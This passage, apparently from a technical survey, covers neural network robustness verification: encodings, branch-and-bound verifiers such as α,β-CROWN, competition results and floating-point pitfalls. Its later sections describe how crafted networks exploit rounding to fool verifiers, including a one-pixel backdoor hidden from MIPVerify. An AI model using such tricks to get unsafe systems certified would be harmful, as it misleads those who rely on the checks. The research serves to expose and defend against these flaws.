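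They tested the encoding on 100 images per network, with a limit of 2,000 seconds. On their largest network, with nine layers of 200 neurons, the encoding alone settled 22 images at ε = 0.018, compared with 21 for a standard big-M encoding. On the images that did not time out, it reduced the average time by 10% to 34%, depending on the network. But the standard encoding in their paper uses the same constant M on both sides, the choice that made MIPVerify so slow. The gain over a well-tuned encoding could therefore differ.

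On the largest network, the full LayerABS verifier settled 75 images, compared with 53 for MIPVerify. LayerABS settled 74 with the standard encoding, so most of the improvement did not come from the new encoding. LayerABS first tries fast bound propagation, then encodes only the last two layers exactly, and encodes the whole network only if both fail. On this network, bound propagation proved 38 images robust and the partly exact encoding proved another 37. The remaining 25 timed out before LayerABS reached the full encoding.

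*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formulates the problem for a different kind of machine, the Ising solver. This is special hardware, often optical or quantum, that searches for the values of many two-valued variables that minimize a quadratic formula. These machines can handle only a limited number of variables, so the encoding must be compact.

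Their encoding numbers the linear pieces of an activation function in binary, so a function with 32 pieces needs five binary variables instead of 32. On an MNIST network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, this halved the number of binary variables compared with an encoding that uses one per piece. It saves nothing for a ReLU, which has only two pieces and which the big-M encoding already represents with a single binary variable. It does reduce the number for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which Li and colleagues bound above and below with two step functions. With 32 steps in each, a neuron needs 10 binary variables instead of 64.

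In Li and colleagues' hybrid method, the Ising solver proposes a pattern of which pieces are in use, and an ordinary linear program checks whether any input produces it. If none does, the program adds a constraint that excludes that pattern along with many others. A proof of robustness requires that no dangerous pattern remains. An Ising machine searches heuristically, so its failure to find another pattern doesn't prove that none remains. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees concern the mathematical formulation and that a practical implementation can miss the best solution.

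### Searching for the smallest change

To find the nearest adversarial example to an image x₀, the solver treats the distance as a quantity to minimize. For the ℓ∞ distance, it minimizes a new variable t subject to

−t ≤ xⱼ − x₀ⱼ ≤ t for every pixel j

and to the constraint that some other label scores at least as high as the original one. The distance itself needs no binary variables.

The two-ReLU network can serve as a classifier that labels an input "high" if y is at least 1 and "low" otherwise. The starting point (0, 0) is "low". To find how far it must move to become "high", we can bound y over all inputs within distance t of it. Interval bounds give an upper limit of 4t and the triangle relaxation gives 3t, while the true maximum is 2t.

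Interval bounds therefore prove that no change smaller than 1/4 can alter the label, and the relaxation raises this bound to 1/3. An attack that finds (0.6, 0) proves that a change of 0.6 is enough. The true minimum lies between 1/3 and 0.6, and only an exact search establishes that it is 0.5, reached at (0.5, 0), for example. Tjeng and colleagues found similar gaps on their small MNIST networks, where the best lower bound from a relaxation was less than half the true minimum.

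In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used exact minima to judge attacks and defenses. Reluplex answers only yes-or-no questions, so they found each minimum by binary search. They started with an adversarial example from the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong gradient-based method. They then used Reluplex to check whether one existed within a given distance, and raised or lowered the distance according to the answer until the remaining interval was shorter than 0.001.

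Their MNIST network had three hidden layers of 24 neurons and was 97% accurate. They took ten images and tried to make the network classify each one as each of the nine other digits, for 90 searches in all. They repeated the searches on a second version of the network that had undergone adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the network to classify them correctly.

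| ℓ∞ distance, finished searches only | Finished | Attack's average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| After adversarial training | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

For both networks, the exact search improved on the attack by an average of about 12%. In many cases the improvement was 30% or 40%, because the attack had followed the gradient to a local minimum. Carlini and colleagues conclude that iterative attacks come close to optimal, but that conclusion is based on the searches that finished, which were the easier ones. Across all 90 searches on the original network, the attack's average distance was 0.063, which is higher than the average for the finished searches alone. The unfinished searches therefore had larger distances on average, and nobody knows how far the attack was from optimal in those cases.

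Across the 35 searches that finished on both networks, adversarial training increased the average smallest adversarial change from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. In seven of the 35 cases, it made the network easier to fool, by an average of 12.8%.

Such a result holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, because the solver has proved that no closer adversarial example exists. Earlier defenses often looked successful only because existing attacks failed against them. But the proof covers only ten images and one network with 72 hidden neurons. Carlini and colleagues hope that a defense that works on a small network will also work on a large one, which the proof does not establish.

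### Tree ensembles and unfinished searches

Exact adversarial search also works on models without usable gradients. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether a pixel is darker than 0.3, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees, and the sign of the total determines the class. Small changes to the input usually leave the total unchanged, so an attacker can't use a gradient.

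Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, wrote the search as a mixed-integer program without big-M constants. Each distinct question in the trees gets a binary variable. If p₁ stands for "the pixel is below 0.3" and p₂ for "the pixel is below 0.7", the constraint p₁ ≤ p₂ rules out contradictory answers. Each leaf also has a variable, and further constraints ensure that exactly one leaf per tree is selected and that it matches the answers. The ensemble's total is a weighted sum of the leaf variables, and a constraint requires its sign to change. The distance is also a weighted sum, because the answers determine which interval each pixel falls in, and the smallest change moves the pixel to the point in that interval closest to its original value.

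One study trained several kinds of model to distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s and attacked each on the same 100 images. The two tree ensembles, one with 1,000 trees and one with 80, misclassified at most 0.25% of the test images, but they were the easiest models to fool under all four of the study's distance measures.

Gurobi found the exact smallest adversarial change for the trees and the linear models, but the distances for a neural network and a support vector machine came from heuristic attacks, which can only overestimate it. The support vector machine appeared to be the most robust of the original models, but a better attack might have found closer adversarial examples.

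Kantchelian and colleagues then trained a hardened ensemble on more than 11 million adversarial examples, each with at most 28 changed pixels. The exact search on this model had not finished after a day, so they instead gave Gurobi a good attack to start from and reported the best attack it found within an hour.

The hardened model required more altered pixels to change its decision than any other model in the study, but it was easier to fool than the original ensemble by the other three distance measures. Although both findings come from unfinished searches, the second is more secure because an adversarial example is valid even if the search that found it stopped early. If the best attack found on the hardened model is already smaller than the proven minimum for the original, finishing the search could only widen the difference.

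The claim of improvement lacks this protection, because a longer search might find an attack that changes fewer pixels. To prove it, the solver would have to finish, or at least rule out all attacks below some number of pixels. Branch and bound gives such a lower bound even when stopped early, because no undiscovered attack can change fewer pixels than the lowest bound among the cases still open. If that bound exceeded the original ensemble's minimum, it would prove that hardening had worked on that image, even if the hardened model's exact minimum remained unknown.

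## Branch and bound on graphics processors

General-purpose solvers such as Gurobi usually bound each case in the search tree by solving a linear program. The standard methods for solving one take a long series of steps, each depending on the one before. A graphics processor (GPU) does little to speed this up, because it is fast only when it performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once.

The leading verifiers use a bound that takes less computation than solving a linear program and consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. This bound can be looser than the linear program's, so the verifier may have to examine more cases, but it can bound thousands of them at once. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* concludes that the best tools are converging on this approach.

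*Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, illustrates why linear programs became impractical. A verifier using one extra constraint to tighten the lower and upper bounds of every neuron in an image classifier with about 76,000 parameters would have to solve 152,000 optimization problems for a single case in the tree. The paper's routine for such problems ran about 880 times as fast as Gurobi.

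α,β-CROWN is the most successful of the new verifiers and has won the annual competition every year since 2021. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to run it from MATLAB on the collision-avoidance networks.

### Linear bounds carried backward

The "CROWN" in the name is a form of bound propagation that starts at the output and works backward. To find a lower bound on the output, the verifier first writes it as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs. It then replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line. If the ReLU's input a lies between l and u, two lines enclose its output:

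αa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1

The upper line is the top side of the triangle from the mixed-integer encoding. The verifier uses the lower line where the ReLU's weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative, so the result may be too low but is never too high. Stable ReLUs are already linear, so they don't need these lines.

This gives a lower bound in terms of the layer's inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. The verifier substitutes those sums and repeats the procedure until only the network's own inputs remain:

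output ≥ c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

If each input has its own range, the smallest value of this formula is easy to find by setting each input with a positive coefficient to the bottom of its range and each input with a negative coefficient to the top.

Interval arithmetic replaces numbers with ranges at every layer, whereas CROWN does so only at the end, after combining terms from the same input, which can cancel. In the two-ReLU network of the previous section, such cancellation lowered the bound from 4 to 3. But the verifier needs l and u for every unstable ReLU before it can draw the lines, so it runs a similar backward calculation from each hidden neuron to get them.

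### Alpha: tuning the slopes

The choice of α can decide whether a proof succeeds. Take a network that computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.2

for x between −1 and 1, and suppose we want to prove that f is always positive. Replacing ReLU(x) with αx gives f(x) ≥ (α − 0.5)x + 0.2.

| Slope α | Lower bound on f | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 − 0.5x | −0.3, at x = 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 + 0.5x | −0.3, at x = −1 |
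| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2, everywhere |

Only the slope of 0.5 proves the property, and its bound equals the true minimum.

A real network has thousands of slopes, and α-CROWN tunes them together by gradient ascent. It calculates how the bound would change with each slope, moves every slope a little in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats. This is essentially how developers train a network's weights, so the verifier can use the same software and hardware. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tuning can stop at any point without making the proof unsound.

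### Beta: using the split constraints

If tuning isn't enough, the verifier splits an unstable ReLU into two cases. Each case covers only part of the input region, but the simple minimum is still taken over the full input ranges.

Suppose the verifier splits on a ReLU whose input is x₁ + x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. In the case x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the backward calculation gives

output ≥ x₁ + 2x₂ + 2

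The smallest value of this formula over the whole square is −1, at the point (−1, −1). But that point doesn't belong to the case, because x₁ + x₂ is −2 there. To take the restriction into account, the verifier subtracts β(x₁ + x₂), where β is a number that is at least 0:

output ≥ x₁ + 2x₂ + 2 − β(x₁ + x₂) = (1 − β)x₁ + (2 − β)x₂ + 2

Within the case, the subtracted amount is never negative, so the new formula is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the formula becomes x₂ + 2, which is at least 1 everywhere on the square, so the output is positive throughout the case.

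The verifier gives every split a Lagrange multiplier, β, and tunes these multipliers by gradient ascent along with the slopes. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that this removes the need to solve a linear program for each case. The software underlying α,β-CROWN can bound up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one pass. In one of the paper's experiments, ten rounds with up to 4,096 cases per batch covered 49,888 cases.

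α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. It first computes tight ranges for the neurons with α-CROWN and then passes them to Gurobi as the constants of the encoding.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes and multipliers can't always close the gap between the bound and the true value. The triangle is the smallest convex region containing the graph of a ReLU between l and u, so no convex relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can be tighter. Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019.

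For the two-ReLU network, the relaxation gives an upper bound of 3, but the true maximum is 2. Each ReLU's input range, −2 to 2, is already exact, so there is no tighter range that would lower the bound. Tuning α can't lower it either, because an upper bound on this output uses only the upper lines.

One way past the barrier is to consider several ReLUs together. Here the ReLU inputs are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If both are positive, the outputs add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, the other output is 0 and the total is again at most 2. So a verifier can add the constraint

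first output + second output ≤ 2

and get the exact bound without splitting. Neither ReLU implies this constraint by itself.

The difficulty is choosing which ReLUs to combine. A network with 1,000 unstable ReLUs has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and each joint constraint takes some work to derive. Branching also gets past the barrier, because a ReLU known to be active or inactive needs no triangle relaxation. However, the number of cases can double with every split.

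α,β-CROWN combines the two methods by adding cutting planes, inequalities that tighten the relaxation like those Kim and Luedtke used for binarized networks. One of its components, BICCOS, derives them from the search tree. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample has ReLU 3 active and ReLU 8 inactive. With z = 1 for active and z = 0 for inactive, it can add

z₃ ≤ z₈

This excludes the combination everywhere else in the tree. It also tightens the relaxation when neither ReLU's state is fixed, because it rules out fractional values such as z₃ = 0.7 and z₈ = 0.2.

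### NeuralSAT: learning from failed cases

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, reaches a similar result by following the design of an SMT solver. A SAT part chooses which ReLUs are active, and a theory part computes bounds on the network to check whether a counterexample is still possible. When the theory part rules out a combination, such as ReLU 3 active and ReLU 8 inactive, NeuralSAT records the clause "ReLU 3 is inactive, or ReLU 8 is active".

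If the search later makes ReLU 3 active in another part of the tree, unit propagation makes ReLU 8 active too. Short clauses are the most useful. A clause that lists all 20 splits leading to a failed case excludes only that case, so the solver benefits if it can show that a few of the splits were enough to cause the failure.

NeuralSAT's developers also emphasize that it runs on all kinds of benchmarks without tuning, which they say many other modern tools need.

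### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. The organizers ran them on rented machines of equal cost, and the teams had to choose their tools' settings before the final test sets were public. The time limits for all queries in a benchmark could total at most six hours.

A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and got nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. The organizers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, which gave small benchmarks the same weight as large ones.

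The main track had 16 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 1,600. α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9, NeuralSAT 1,430.2 and PyRAT 1,228.4. PyRAT ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, so a high ranking did not require one.

α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in this track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The total overstates its success on large networks, because 1,080 of the queries concern two small text classifiers with 128 hidden neurons each. The table shows its results on six benchmarks, including VGG-16 from the competition's second track.

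| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench, randomly generated networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| MalBeware, malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | About 4,000 | 131 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA, small image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
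| TinyImageNet, photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16, full-size photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

All but one of the 124 unsolved queries in the main track came from the CORA, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team had removed queries that plain CROWN could prove, so their success rates are lower than they would be for randomly chosen images.

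VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its queries. The queries range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values (three color values for each pixel in a 224-by-224 image). The tool nnenum solved 15 of them without a graphics card, so most were not especially hard. As the MIPVerify experiments showed, even a large network can be easy to verify if almost all of its ReLUs are stable.

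The 2026 competition, held in Lisbon in July, was larger. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 queries on 553 networks. α,β-CROWN won again, PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth.

A newcomer, Vibecheck, took second place. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines most of the methods in this section, including bound propagation with tuned slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. A high ranking doesn't prove that a verifier has no bugs, because the organizers don't know the right answer to most queries in advance.

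Another new entry, SuperSimple, came ninth without branching. It searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if neither gives a proof. It finished ahead of nnenum, although nnenum entered only 12 of the 30 benchmarks and SuperSimple entered all of them. The eight tools ranked above it all used a machine with a GPU.

### What makes a query hard

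The Relusplitter benchmark provides direct evidence that unstable ReLUs make verification hard, because it rewrites networks to turn stable ReLUs into unstable ones. The 2025 benchmark mixed rewritten networks with originals, all with at most 625,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved 171 of its 220 queries, and nnenum solved 24.

Allowing larger changes to the image makes more ReLUs unstable. If every pixel can change by up to ε, the input to a first-layer neuron can change by up to ε times the sum of its weights' absolute values. For a neuron with 784 weights of average absolute value 0.05, this sum is about 39. Its ReLU is then unstable if its input for the original image is within about 0.39 of zero when ε = 0.01, or within about 3.9 when ε = 0.1.

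Some verified changes are extremely small. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a network must recognize an object in a room while the camera moves or turns. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 queries in 2025, but the camera moves or turns by amounts such as 0.01 millimeters or 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera would move much further in normal use.

Bounds tend to get looser in deeper networks because errors accumulate from layer to layer. Suppose each layer takes two numbers and returns their sum and their difference. If both numbers start between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic doubles the range at every layer and reaches ±1,024 after ten layers. The true range is only ±32, because each pair of layers multiplies both numbers by 2. CROWN would compute this range exactly because the example contains no ReLUs. In a real network, every layer with unstable ReLUs adds some error to CROWN's bounds too.

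### Reducing the number of cases

When the lower bound for a case is too weak to prove the property, a verifier normally discards the bound and splits the case again. But the formula that gives the bound may still show that part of the region is safe, and Zhou and colleagues found a way to use this information.

Suppose a counterexample needs an output of 0 or less, both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and CROWN has found that

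output ≥ 2x₁ + x₂ + 2

The right side can be as low as −1, so this does not prove the property. But any counterexample must satisfy 2x₁ + x₂ + 2 ≤ 0. Since x₁ and x₂ are both at least −1, x₁ can be at most −0.5 and x₂ at most 0. The verifier can therefore discard seven eighths of the square before it splits again.

Zhou and colleagues call this step relaxed clipping. It shrinks the input region, which tightens the bounds for all neurons at once. A more expensive version, complete clipping, uses the constraint to tighten the bounds of selected neurons directly, with a single multiplier like β. On a benchmark about the stability of neural network controllers, clipping reduced the number of cases by up to 96%. It also let the verifier finish two harder control problems on which it had timed out before:

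| Control problem | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 1,602 s | 484 s | 142 s |
| Flying a quadrotor | Timed out | 209,504 s | 78,818 s |
| Flying a quadrotor, large version | Timed out | Timed out | 104,614 s |

The last run took 29 hours. Complete clipping is not always worthwhile. On a benchmark of networks for databases and video streaming, it took 2,846 seconds, compared with 1,581 seconds without clipping.

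The choice of where to split also affects the number of cases. A verifier with lookahead tries several possible splits, computes bounds for the resulting cases, and keeps the split that looks best. A trial can also show, for instance, that a ReLU can't be active in any counterexample, so the verifier can set it to inactive without splitting. In tests with Marabou and α,β-CROWN, lookahead increased the number of solved queries by up to 57%.

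### GPU memory

A fast search still has to fit into the GPU's memory. The weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed 26.8 gigabytes to run CROWN on a network with one such layer. They therefore tried two methods from the training of large models to divide the work between two GPUs.

In tensor parallelism, each GPU stores half of the weights and performs half of the calculation. This reduced the peak memory to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. But in deeper networks, computing exact CROWN bounds for the ReLUs inside the divided layers would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds for those ReLUs instead. The final bounds remained valid but became much looser with depth:

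| MNIST network, layers of 256 neurons | Largest difference from the bounds on one GPU |
|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.00000006 |
| 4 layers | 5.64 |
| 6 layers | 792 |

The second method, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage. Each GPU stores half of every weight matrix, assembles the full matrix just before using it, and then deletes the full copy. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds are bitwise identical to those from a single GPU. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% for networks with layers of at least 4,096 neurons, but the savings were negligible for layers of 1,024 neurons or fewer.

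These savings apply to CROWN without branching. In a full branch-and-bound search, the verifier stores a separate set of slopes for each case in the batch, and the slopes soon take up far more memory than the weights. For an MNIST network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes. For the larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks, they took up over 4 gigabytes, compared with 95 megabytes for the weights. Dividing the weights between two GPUs increased this network's peak memory from 4,611 to 4,642 megabytes per GPU.

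A verifier can save memory by using smaller batches, but then it covers fewer cases per round. With a batch size of 512 instead of 4,096, peak memory on the MNIST network fell from 1,537 to 212 megabytes, and ten rounds covered 6,236 cases instead of 49,888. As next steps, Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest dividing the slopes among GPUs and giving each GPU a different part of the input region. The second step would speed up the search but would not help with a network whose weights don't fit on one GPU.

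## When a verified network still fails: rounding and solver bugs

A proof that assumes a network computes with exact real numbers may not hold for the deployed program, which rounds the result of almost every operation. The verifier usually computes in floating point too, so its calculations can contain rounding errors, and it can also have bugs.

### How the order of addition changes a result

Take a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The exact total is 101.2.

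| Order | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large number first | 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100, and the same happens twice more | 100 |
| Small numbers first | 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2, then 100 + 1.2 = 101.2, which rounds to 101 | 101 |

Suppose a network's output is this sum, and we want to prove that the output is greater than 100. A solver that reasons about real numbers can prove this property, but a program that adds the large number first violates it.

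Real computers keep about 7 digits in single precision and 16 in double precision, so the errors are much smaller. But a network performs many operations, and its decision can depend on a tiny difference between two scores. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, changed one pixel of an image by at most a millionth. The scores varied erratically, even though no ReLU changed state, so the network should have been exactly linear over that range.

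### Violating inputs for verified networks

Jia and Rinard used this effect against MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier that passes its problems to Gurobi. They trained one small convolutional network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and from each dataset took 32 images on which MIPVerify had proved the network robust. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just report the network as robust, then looked for a misclassified image within the supposedly safe distance of the darkened one.

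PyTorch, the library that ran the networks, offers several routines for the same convolution. Jia and Rinard tested five of them, for a total of 320 cases, and found violating inputs in 82. Every routine failed on both datasets. The Winograd method, which is faster but less accurate than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82, the most of any routine. Gurobi calculates in double precision, while PyTorch ran in single precision, and the two perform their operations in different orders.

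The starting images were borderline by design, so 82 out of 320 does not estimate the failure rate for ordinary photographs. The result matters most when someone is deliberately searching for failures.

CROWN, the bound-propagation method, did better in this test because it is less precise. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false proofs for the darkened images. Jia and Rinard could get a false proof from CROWN only by designing the network themselves.

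Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also designed a network for which a verifier, MIPVerify, gives a wrong answer. The network contains a sum in which a small number is lost to rounding if the terms are added in the wrong order. The deployed network uses an order that preserves the small number, but the solver does not. MIPVerify then reports that all inputs belong to one class when some belong to the other. MIPVerify failed on the basic version of this network in every setting they tried, with Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK as the underlying solver.

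This error can make the verified and actual behavior differ completely, not just in borderline cases. Zombori and colleagues also showed how such a component could give a digit classifier a backdoor that the verifier misses and that can be activated by changing one pixel. A developer could use this to get an unsafe system certified. Slightly perturbing the weights defeats this attack, but the researchers expect that others are possible.

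### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

The same problem arose without an attacker at the 2025 verification competition. The organizers check each counterexample by running the network on it with onnxruntime, a standard program for running networks. Some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* therefore gives two sets of scores. The zero-tolerance scores count a counterexample only if it violates the property on the organizers' machine. The other scores also accept a counterexample that misses a violation by at most 0.000001.

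The table gives the number of wrong answers in the main track, including reported violations without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Zero tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 | Source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | Text classifiers |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | – |
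| nnenum | 0 | 0 | – |

Wu (2025) told participants in an email, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, that the tolerance changed the ranking only by swapping fifth and sixth place. But it made a large difference on individual benchmarks. On CIFAR-100, NNV had the highest score with zero tolerance and a score of 0 with the tolerance.

The zero-tolerance scores also contain contradictions. On CIFAR-100's 200 queries, NNV received points for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples. These total 219, so on at least 19 queries NNV earned points for proving a property and α,β-CROWN for refuting it.

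However, the tolerance can penalize a correct proof. If the correct label wins by only 0.0000005 at the worst input, the property is true, but that input still counts as a counterexample under the second scoring. This may explain PyRAT's two wrong answers, since they count as wrong only with the tolerance.

Verifiers can also make errors unrelated to rounding. SobolBox samples inputs and optimizes from the most promising ones, and its developer describes its "verified" answers as high-confidence but unsound. NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and that method may have produced some of NNV's false proofs.

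### Benchmarks with known answers

The organizers don't know the right answer to most queries, but the authors of two benchmarks knew theirs in advance.

SAT ReLU is a benchmark of 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas. Exactly half of the networks have a counterexample, so the benchmark can expose both false proofs and false alarms. SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers under both scorings, and the other tools gave none.

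Every property in SoundnessBench is false, so the benchmark can expose only false proofs. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 queries, but its own team had built the benchmark. NeuralSAT found counterexamples for 30 and reported 12 properties as verified, while CORA found none and reported 18 as verified.

With the tolerance set to zero, the organizers gave NeuralSAT and CORA points for these 30 false proofs. They scored results using the counterexamples that tools submitted, not the known answers. They plan to consider using the known answers directly in future competitions.

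### Rounding outward

A verifier can protect its own calculations from rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. On the three-digit computer, adding the large number first gives the ranges 100 to 101, then 100 to 102, then 100 to 103. Adding the small numbers first gives 101 to 102. Both final ranges contain the exact total of 101.2.

But a deployed program that adds the large number first returns 100, which lies outside the second range. A verifier using that range would prove that the output is greater than 100, and the program would violate that property. The verifier's arithmetic is correct, but its range contains the real-number result, not the result the program computes.

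In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds a network's output in real-number arithmetic, and practically sound if it bounds the output of the deployed program. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently when deployed. These networks misled every verifier they tested. They also proved that interval analysis has the same weakness, even with careful rounding.

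A verifier can close this gap by rounding outward while following the program's own precision and order of operations. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results cover. Switching to the Winograd method or to a lower-precision chip could invalidate the proof.

PyRAT is one of the few verifiers that round outward, but Tsao and Talbot explain in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that it does so only on a CPU. Its GPU version uses PyTorch, which does not let a program choose the direction of rounding.

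In the 2025 competition, PyRAT ran without a GPU and settled 14 of the 18 queries on VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, so size alone does not rule out outward rounding. It is harder to isolate how much time outward rounding adds. On the first ACAS Xu query, PyRAT took 13.2 seconds and nnenum took 1.4. According to Zombori and colleagues, nnenum's developers deliberately gave up numerical reliability for speed, but the two tools also differ in other ways.

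Tsao and Talbot built JET, a GPU solver that rounds outward. It divides the problem into smaller and smaller boxes and represents each ReLU directly as a maximum, without a binary variable. They tested it on SAT ReLU, whose largest network has about 35,000 parameters. JET's answers were numerically sound, while several leading verifiers produced unsound conclusions.

Another approach is to verify the program's code, including every rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 verification tasks. These are the results for three of them in their basic configuration:

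| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |

ESBMC made no mistakes in this configuration, but it ran out of time or memory on more than four fifths of the tasks. A tool that models the right arithmetic can still give false proofs if it has bugs, as PeSCo did.

### Certificates and exact arithmetic

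A certificate removes the need to trust the solver. For a ReLU network, it can consist of the tree of cases and a short proof for each closed case. For example, in the two-ReLU network from the section on mixed-integer programming, when both ReLUs are active, the output is y = 2x₁ and x₁ is at most 1. So y is at most 2, and this case contains no counterexample to "y is at most 2.5".

A list of multipliers proves that y > 2.5 is impossible. Multiplying x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, so y ≤ 2, which contradicts y > 2.5. The solver may need a long calculation to find the multipliers, but a checker only has to multiply and add, which it can do with exact fractions. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a list exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

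Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, writes certificates based on this lemma, and a separate program checks them. In tests on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, Marabou produced a certificate in almost all cases, with little extra running time. Certificates grow with the search because every closed case needs its own list. The competition does not yet require certificates, although its organizers name this as a long-term goal.

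An exact mixed-integer solver avoids rounding errors by calculating with fractions throughout. This is slow partly because the fractions get longer. A single-precision weight has up to 24 binary digits, so the product of ten weights can have 240. Proof logs also take time, and they roughly doubled the running time of the set-theory computation in the first section.

In 2020, Jia and Rinard knew of no one who had applied exact mixed-integer solvers to neural networks, and they doubted that the solvers would be fast enough. They added that the verifier would also have to compute the bounds in its encoding exactly. An error in MIPVerify's ReLU constants, for example, would give the exact solver the wrong problem.

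Exact checking would have detected the false proofs in Zombori and colleagues' experiment, because their network has a counterexample in real arithmetic and so no valid certificate of its safety can exist. But exact checking would not detect a violation that occurs only in floating point.

### Low precision and language models

Developers often run large language models in 16-bit formats, which keep only two or three decimal digits. In one of them, bfloat16, the numbers between 128 and 256 are spaced 1 apart, so adding 0.4 to 200 gives 200.

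Lower precision also makes it harder to leave a safety margin. A standard worst-case bound on the rounding error of a weighted sum is

n × u × S

where n is the number of terms, u is the largest relative error of one operation, and S is the sum of the terms' absolute values. For the neuron with 784 weights in the previous section, S is at most about 39 if the inputs lie between 0 and 1. In single precision, u is about 0.00000006 and the bound is about 0.002. In the 16-bit format float16, u is about 0.0005 and the bound is about 15.

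A verifier could easily allow for an error of 0.002, but allowing for an error of 15 would make most properties impossible to prove. Actual errors are usually far smaller than the bound, and programs can reduce them by keeping the running total in a more precise format. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) found that even guarantees from a formally verified certifier can fail in floating point, and that the problem is worse in float16.

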